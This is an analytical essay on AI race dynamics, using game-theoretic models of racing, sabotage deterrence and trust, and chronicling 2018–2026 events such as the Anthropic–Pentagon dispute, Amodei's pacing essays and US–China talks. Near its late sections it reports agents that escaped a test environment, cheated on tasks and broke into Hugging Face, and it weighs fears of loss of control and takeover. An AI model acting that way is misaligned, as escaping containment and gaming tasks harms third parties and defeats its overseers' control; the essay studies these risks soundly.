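This advice follows from the survival reading of the proverb, and it applies even if no state wants conquest. Frisch and Peierls reasoned in much the same way in 1940, and given what they knew, it is hard to fault them. The weakest step is probably the claim that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that the leap in military power would have to be very sudden, since otherwise other states would build their own systems and keep up. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies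 to wipe out any lead. If these sceptics are right, a great power could survive the setback of coming second, so it could take the risk of waiting.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, builds the AI. A team gets 1 if it builds the AI safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

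Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *L* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team will therefore overtake if *es* is greater than *L*, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is at most *L*/*e*.

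With complete enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60 percent. Widening the lead to 0.8 instead reduces it to 20 percent. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's point about a healthy lead, but much depends on the lead being large. A country that starts a race and finds its rival close behind is less safe than if neither had raced.

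The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues report that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Working through the model for two complete enemies gives these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill range equal to safety range (*μ* = 1) | Skill range twice as wide (*μ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
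| Its own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own skill nor its rival's has to plan for an average contest. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and two teams that know they are level cut safety almost to nothing. Adding a third team that knows nothing about skill raises the danger in the first column from 50 to 67 percent. But knowing a rival's skill makes no difference on average in that column, and with half the enmity it can even lower the danger there from 56 to 42 percent, because a team that knows it is well ahead has less need to cut safety.

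In past arms control, better information about the other side usually made limits easier because states could choose to hold back, whereas every team in the model has to race. Satellites helped in the 1970s because they could show that a rival was keeping to a limit, which let the other side hold back too. News that a rival has nearly caught up makes holding back harder. A government that opens its laboratories to reassure a rival would therefore do better to reveal whether it is running a forbidden project than how good its models are.

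There is some evidence from outside the model that time pressure makes developers cut safety. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. No foreign rival was close to building an Osprey, so an ordinary budget deadline can have the same effect as a race. Ending the rivalry with China would therefore not by itself make AI companies patient.

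### When the winner is also in danger

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner power over every other state, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions but try to show that they are reasons not to race.

Then China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, with hackers, conventional weapons or possibly worse. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments know what is at stake. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because it needs enormous data centres. If China thinks it can win, the race is close, and the United States may lose it.

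The winner would then have to control a system assumed to be strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it lost control, it would face the same threat it had feared from its rival. The case for racing depends on a sudden leap in ability, and researchers expect control to be hardest in that situation. Even if the winner kept control, a few officials or company executives would hold power that no court or legislature could check, which conflicts with the aim of defending democracy.

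Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. But their conclusion depends on how likely loss of control is, and they decline to say.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Mutual restraint is worth 4, as before, and sole possession of a superintelligence that stays under control is worth 10. A state is destroyed if its rival wins or the AI escapes control, and either outcome is worth −98. The chance that a race ends in loss of control is *d*. If both states race and the AI stays under control, each state is equally likely to win.

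Racing is then worth 10 − 108*d* if the rival holds back, and −44 − 54*d* if the rival races too. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival holds back and −98 if the rival races. Restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is at least 9(1 − *d*)/(8 + 9*d*).

| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough |
| 5% | No amount is enough |
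| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 36% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is below about 5.6 percent and a trust dilemma if it is above that. So Katzke and Futerman are right if governments believe the danger is more than slight. Even then, a government that puts it at 10 percent will race unless it is almost sure that its rival won't. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind.

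The model also treats each state as a single actor. A concentration of power could ruin the country for everyone else, a payoff of −98, yet be worth 10 to the few people who would hold it, and they may be the ones who decide.

A shared danger could help because it changes what a state gains by racing. In the nuclear examples, a state that wrongly trusted its rival might lose everything, while a state that raced and won was fairly safe. In an AI race, the winner may be destroyed too, and the more likely that seems, the less a state needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. Convincing evidence that advanced AI is hard to control might therefore help an agreement more than better relations between the two governments would.

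### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect trust to hold rivals back, so they propose that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of what it has built. Its rivals therefore have reason to secretly sabotage the training of its models and, if that fails, to attack its data centres. They argue that no government will try to gain sole control if every government expects this response.

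They think the great powers are already close to this situation, because data centres are easy to damage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone was worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and a mutual race 2. If sabotage pulls a racing state back to 2 and works with probability *q*, racing alone is worth 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 4 when *q* is above one-third. Even an unreliable threat of sabotage can therefore make restraint the better choice, provided that carrying it out does not start a war.

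That is a large proviso, because deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it only to threaten retaliation for an unmistakable attack. The target would be a building where engineers are training software that the state thinks is about to become too powerful, and the two governments may well disagree about when the software has reached that point. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively, but by then it might be too late.

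The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their projects or spread them over many sites, which would make sabotage less likely to work and an agreement harder to verify. In 1915, Germany and Britain each justified their next step at sea as a response to the other's last one. A state that discovers a hacker in its training cluster could justify escalation in the same way, though it might not be able to prove who sent the hacker.

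### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race. The United States might lose, humanity might lose control of AI, or the race might start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They add that American policy could create these dangers needlessly, because China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence.

They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear race, and they find that Chinese leaders do not talk, at least in public, as if they intended to be first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and gain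 from policies that help them compete. The US Air Force was in a similar position during the missile gap. Washington has also loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the race is about survival.

The lack of signs counts for less than it would in a more open country. Public speeches are weak evidence about a secret project, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. But failing to find something is good evidence when it would be hard to hide, as the Army's intelligence chief argued about missile sites in 1960. A crash programme for superintelligence would need vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so the missile sites seem the better comparison for now. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that superintelligence was becoming a topic in China, so their judgment may not hold for long.

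Their stronger point is that the belief can be self-fulfilling. A Chinese government with no such plans might adopt them after hearing American leaders promise to dominate the world through AI. This is the security dilemma again, and it can happen even if no one in Washington is lying.

They also propose a form of restraint that does not depend on settling what China intends. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Hatz summarises research on such exchanges by Jeffrey Ding, who found that simple safety ideas are easy to share, while complex ones require engineers to work together and may expose secrets. If making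 AI safe turns out to require detailed knowledge of how the best models work, governments will be much less willing to share it.

### Which precedents carry over

The naval treaties worked because states could count each other's battleships. Outsiders can also count AI chips and the data centres that hold them, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium. The software's abilities are much harder to judge, even for the people who wrote it. Better algorithms will probably also let developers do the same work with fewer chips, so an agreement that limits hardware would have to keep lowering its limits to have the same effect. The history of battleships may therefore be a fair guide for a few years, and after that the history of germ weapons, where compliance is much harder to check.

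AI's civilian uses create another difficulty. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary AI and have few links to the rest of the economy, the combination that has made inspections acceptable in the past. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone", where they expect agreements to fail. The two pairs disagree partly because Katzke and Futerman mean a single giant project, while Vaynman and Volpe mean AI in general. So far the evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that large corporations are already funding several efforts to build superintelligence. Those companies also sell AI to the public, so an inspector looking for a forbidden project would have to search a commercial one.

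No earlier race had private companies in the lead. Governments ordered the dreadnoughts and owned the nuclear weapons, so the work stopped when they agreed to stop it. A government that agrees to limit AI must also make its own companies comply, against the wishes of investors who have spent heavily. But it can also restrain those companies through ordinary law, without waiting for a treaty. The companies can lobby against that law, and the Chinese threat is their most useful argument. Yet AI companies that talk about how dangerous their products could become may help bring about limits on them, as the chemical industry did by talking about the dangers of gas after 1918.

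The speed of AI development could make restraint easier or harder than it was for the naval powers, which had years to react when a rival left a treaty or started building a battleship. If AI developers can copy each other's advances within months, a state that is cheated can recover quickly, so it needs less trust to hold back. But if AI begins to improve itself very fast, a lead of a few months might be permanent, and no notice period would be long enough. Both sides in the debate about racing assume the second case, though nobody yet knows which is right. The first would favour agreement much more.

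The danger that AI could pose to the winner of the race has only faint precedents. At Loos, British gas blew back into British trenches, and at Bari, American mustard gas killed the sailors who had brought it. Those weapons were dangerous to handle, but they could not act against their owners on their own, so there is almost no evidence of how governments would respond to a weapon that could. Governments have often ignored their own experts' warnings about a weapon's effects, as the German navy did in 1917 and Truman did in 1950, but those warnings concerned what the enemy would do next or how many civilians would die. A warning that a weapon may destroy its owner appeals to the desire to survive, which realists consider a state's strongest motive.

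The historian Niall Ferguson suggested in 2026 that the rivalry over AI resembles the Cold War in about 1960. At that time the two superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement, and American politicians feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Cuban missile crisis followed in 1962, the first treaty on testing in 1963, and limits on missiles only in 1972. If Ferguson is right, the absence of any serious agreement on AI does not prove that agreement is impossible, though the superpowers came close to nuclear war before they reached theirs.

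But by 1960 both sides had hydrogen bombs and knew what they could do. Nobody has built superintelligence, and experts still disagree about whether it would give its owner a decisive advantage or escape control. Today's situation is closer to that of the failed Baruch Plan, which several works in Hatz's review study instead. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both knew it. Rivals over AI may have to agree before they have comparable experience of the danger.

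## What governments and companies have done under AI race pressure, 2018 to December 2026

Companies made the first promises of restraint over AI, though no rival had offered anything in return. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone footage. That June Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The usage policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later banned "military and warfare" applications.

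In January 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on military use, though it kept a narrower rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, an arms maker, on defences against drones. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

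The companies gave up little revenue when they made the pledges. Maven was a small contract for Google, but in July 2025 the Pentagon offered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The companies kept their promises for roughly as long as the military had little use for their models, much as the armies of 1914 kept the ban on expanding bullets because they had no use for such bullets. The companies' talk of democracies may well have been sincere, but it doesn't reveal their motives, since a company that only wanted the contracts would have said the same.

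By early 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for work on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. Anthropic agreed to most, but not all, of what the Pentagon wanted.

### Two exceptions

Anthropic had never banned military work, and American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), their terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. These limits on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of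 enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in the department's AI contracts and promised "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

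Amodei defended the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons on different grounds. He argued that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible, so obeying the law was not enough protection. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. The objection to autonomous weapons might therefore disappear as models improve, while the objection to surveillance would probably grow stronger.

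Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy might sabotage or use for spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

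Anthropic refused on 26 February. In its public statement, it accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and that the technology could not safely perform others. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions.

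### The Pentagon's reasons

Pentagon officials worried that they could lose access to Claude during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which left him with "material doubts" about whether the company might shut its software off. Press reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

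The company also said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. But it trains every new version, and a military that wants to stay up to date has to keep installing new ones. A military that buys AI, unlike one that buys rifles, therefore still depends at least to some extent on the manufacturer's opinions after the purchase. A commander has good reason to want to know in advance what the software will refuse to do. Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

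Another argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. Amodei, unlike the president, was not elected. If a company's managers can forbid a lawful military operation, they hold a power that most democracies reserve for governments.

But the law sets fewer limits on autonomous weapons than on older ones. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the main American rule on how much human judgment they require is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. When the department insisted on "all lawful uses", it was therefore asking Anthropic to rely on limits that the department had partly written itself.

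### Two rulings that disagree

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Struck the designation down | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
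| Does an openly stated restriction make a supplier a risk? | No | Yes, whatever the supplier's motives |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its main technical claim by conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. A few days before they called Anthropic a threat, they had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. Soon after calling it a threat, they were still negotiating with it and wrote that "we are very close here".

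Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, took the danger more seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Katsas granted that Anthropic meant well but read the law as covering any supplier that shapes a product so that it may deny the military some function. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a restriction that a contractor states openly, and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

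War had already influenced the Washington case in April, when the same court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online record of the case. American judges have often deferred to the government in wartime, as Lord Atkin's colleagues did in 1941. But in this case another American court had already rejected the government's account of the danger.

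Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in late November.

The dispute has already changed what other companies can expect. In the example about hypocrisy and embarrassment, restraint was possible only when whoever broke a rule first faced a penalty. The Pentagon instead penalized Anthropic, which had kept a rule. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, and its competitors can see that claim in the court filings.

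### A call to slow everyone down

On 12 September 2026, while the appeal was pending, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down the improvement of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One of his two reasons was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing so much of the work of building its successors that progress had become drastically faster. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

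His other reason was an incident that summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they attacked targets unrelated to those tasks. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

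He proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so outsiders could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some such agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

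Evaluators who do not work for a rival company may partly ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, between catching cheats and exposing secrets. A developer would lose less by letting them in than the Soviet army would have lost by letting in Americans. Such evaluators help much less between countries, because China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and no evaluator acceptable to both the Chinese and American governments exists yet.

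Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace its progress and promised outside evaluators similar access. Google's leaders agreed within a day, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them wants to slow down without an assurance that the others won't take advantage.

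A company that would prefer to slow down if the others did is in a trust dilemma, so assurances could help it. The companies' public support for a slowdown does not show which game they are in, since a company that intended to race would also want its competitors to hold back. Investors put pressure on all of them, and AI shares fell in the days after the essay.

### Objections from both sides

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, had followed the essay by asking for a national law that required testing and let the government block unsafe models. Large companies can meet such requirements more easily than small ones. A slowdown also tends to suit whoever is ahead, as Churchill's building holiday would have suited Britain. A company can be worried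 about a danger and still stand to profit from rules against it, so Anthropic's interest in such rules does not make the warning false. But it is a reason to look at what Anthropic itself gave up, and to rely more on evidence from people who do not own its shares.

Trump objected that the United States was in a race, writing that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). But that month the White House also published an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, called for industry-wide steps similar to his own first step, and Trump agreed with Xi to talk about the subject.

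Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much too short for the United States to gain that time by slowing down on its own. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

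This plan resembles Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal more than the committee majority's, because it seeks a mutual commitment and can be reversed. But it is riskier, because nobody knows whether a country that fell behind in superintelligence could catch up, whereas the United States could have responded to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with hundreds of atomic bombs.

### What the companies then did

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law with five main elements. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

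A wait would matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose AI does all the research, and each new model works twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the older model does only seven days' worth of the new model's work, so each generation of models takes seven days longer. That adds about 4 percent to a generation that would otherwise take 160 days, and 35 percent to one that would take 20 days. The rule would barely slow a company whose models improve slowly, but it would prevent improvements from following each other within days.

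Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wanted the law to require. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as recently as 9 November, so the pause had probably had little effect on customers by then.

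Anthropic had also kept its promise about evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began its assessment under an agreement made in October. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding was awkward for a company whose head was asking everyone to slow down, but outside evaluators with real access are supposed to produce such findings.

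Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very fast progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months. The pause in training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the pause, though Lifland suspects this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with a wide range of outcomes, and they suggest that Anthropic's restraint was real but small.

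A step this small is to be expected from a company that had just gone public and had no promise from its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not think that two weeks would make it lose the race, which may also be the best reason to doubt that the two weeks will do much for safety. In the sequel, Amodei described Anthropic's steps as unilateral, so the other companies were still free to build on their newest models immediately.

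### Selling chips and withholding them

While calling for talks with China, Amodei also demanded that the United States keep restricting the sale of AI chips to it. The American government began these restrictions in October 2022, when it blocked exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, designed slightly weaker chips to stay within them. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the rules, agreeing to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

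An export control limits the rival instead of the state that imposes it, so it is not restraint in the sense used for treaties, but it can make restraint by that state easier. Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead and has other ways of slowing China down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees and lists three bills on chips that Amodei supports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips end up, which might one day help governments verify an agreement as well as enforce a ban on sales.

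The effect of chip controls on China is less helpful. In the first payoff table, a state that held back while its rival raced received 0, and each state needed to be at least 67 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Suppose that chip controls raise that payoff to 1 for the United States, which has a larger lead, and lower it to −2 for China, which would have further to catch up. The United States would then need to be only 50 percent confident that China would hold back, but China would need to be 80 percent confident that the United States would. An agreement requires both states to be confident enough, so the controls could make one harder to reach even as they make it safer for the United States to hold back.

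Chinese leaders could also see the combined offer as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as a request to accept limits while the other side keeps its advantage. But a rival short of chips has more reason to want a deal that relaxes the controls. The United States would have to be willing to loosen them in exchange, and Amodei wants to keep them in place.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government appeared to want software to launch its missiles, so neither gave up much, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. The statement is probably still useful, because an official who later proposed handing that decision to software would have to explain why the president should go back on his word.

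When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan quotes both governments' accounts of the meeting in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and they differ in emphasis. The American government described the dialogue and the channel, while the Chinese government said that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that people must keep AI under their control.

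Lonergan, who studies international security, argues that the agreement is a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand each other and make them less likely to start a conflict by accident. The agreement does not stop either country from developing anything or change the balance between them, and it includes no way to verify or enforce compliance. The best-known confidence-building measure is the Cold War "hotline", a teleprinter link that the two governments set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963 without giving up any missiles.

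Such measures need much less trust than a treaty, because they are designed for rivals who expect to keep competing. If the OpenAI agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would have seen a skilled attack coming from American computers and might have responded as if the US government had ordered it. With a working channel, Washington could have quickly warned them that a company had lost control of its software. Beijing might not have believed the warning, however, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. Regular contact beforehand can help officials judge whether such a warning is true.

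Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

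If Bessent described the agreement correctly, Trump had accepted something close to the limit on autonomous weapons that his government had blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on nine months earlier. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a government may accept a limit from a rival power that it will not accept from a supplier. But it is hard to hold either side to an oral promise that only one of them has described. In Walzer's account, hypocrites are constrained by what they have said in public, and these leaders have left themselves room to deny that they promised anything.

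### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to such weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the members gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement.

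Because consensus rules give every military power a veto, supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks and three, including Russia, voted against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed the next one a year later, by which time it had the most advanced AI industry in the world and more to lose from a limit.

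Verification is as hard here as Vaynman and Volpe would expect. A drone that attacks on its own can look identical to one that needs an operator's approval, and a software update could turn one into the other. Russia and Ukraine also jam each other's radio links, which gives both a military reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator. Militaries in Europe kept their gas in storage during the Second World War partly because no major service expected to win with it, but many armed forces now expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

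### How well the proverb fits

Very little in this record suggests that governments have dropped restraint because they feared for their survival. Lin's evidence about the Pentagon is a good test of that explanation because it shows how officials behaved when they were not making their case to the public. They did not act as if they thought a saboteur was inside their systems. A government that thought its country's survival depended on the race would also be unlikely to sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue. Google and OpenAI gave up their promises when military work became more attractive. Competition for ordinary advantages was enough to end restraint, as it was for Falkenhayn at Ypres.

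The evidence does not show that race pressure removes all restraint. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models, so legal limits still applied, and Anthropic refused two uses despite considerable harm to itself. Its refusal is weaker evidence about states, which have made few promises about AI that they could break.

The calls for a slowdown fit neither reading. Amodei and his competitors asked for limits because they were afraid of what they were building, whereas fear for survival is supposed to make rivals drop their limits. Fear of AI has so far led to a two-week wait at one company and a delay in one training run. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay in January if its safety work has not gone well enough, but its rivals have made no such promise.
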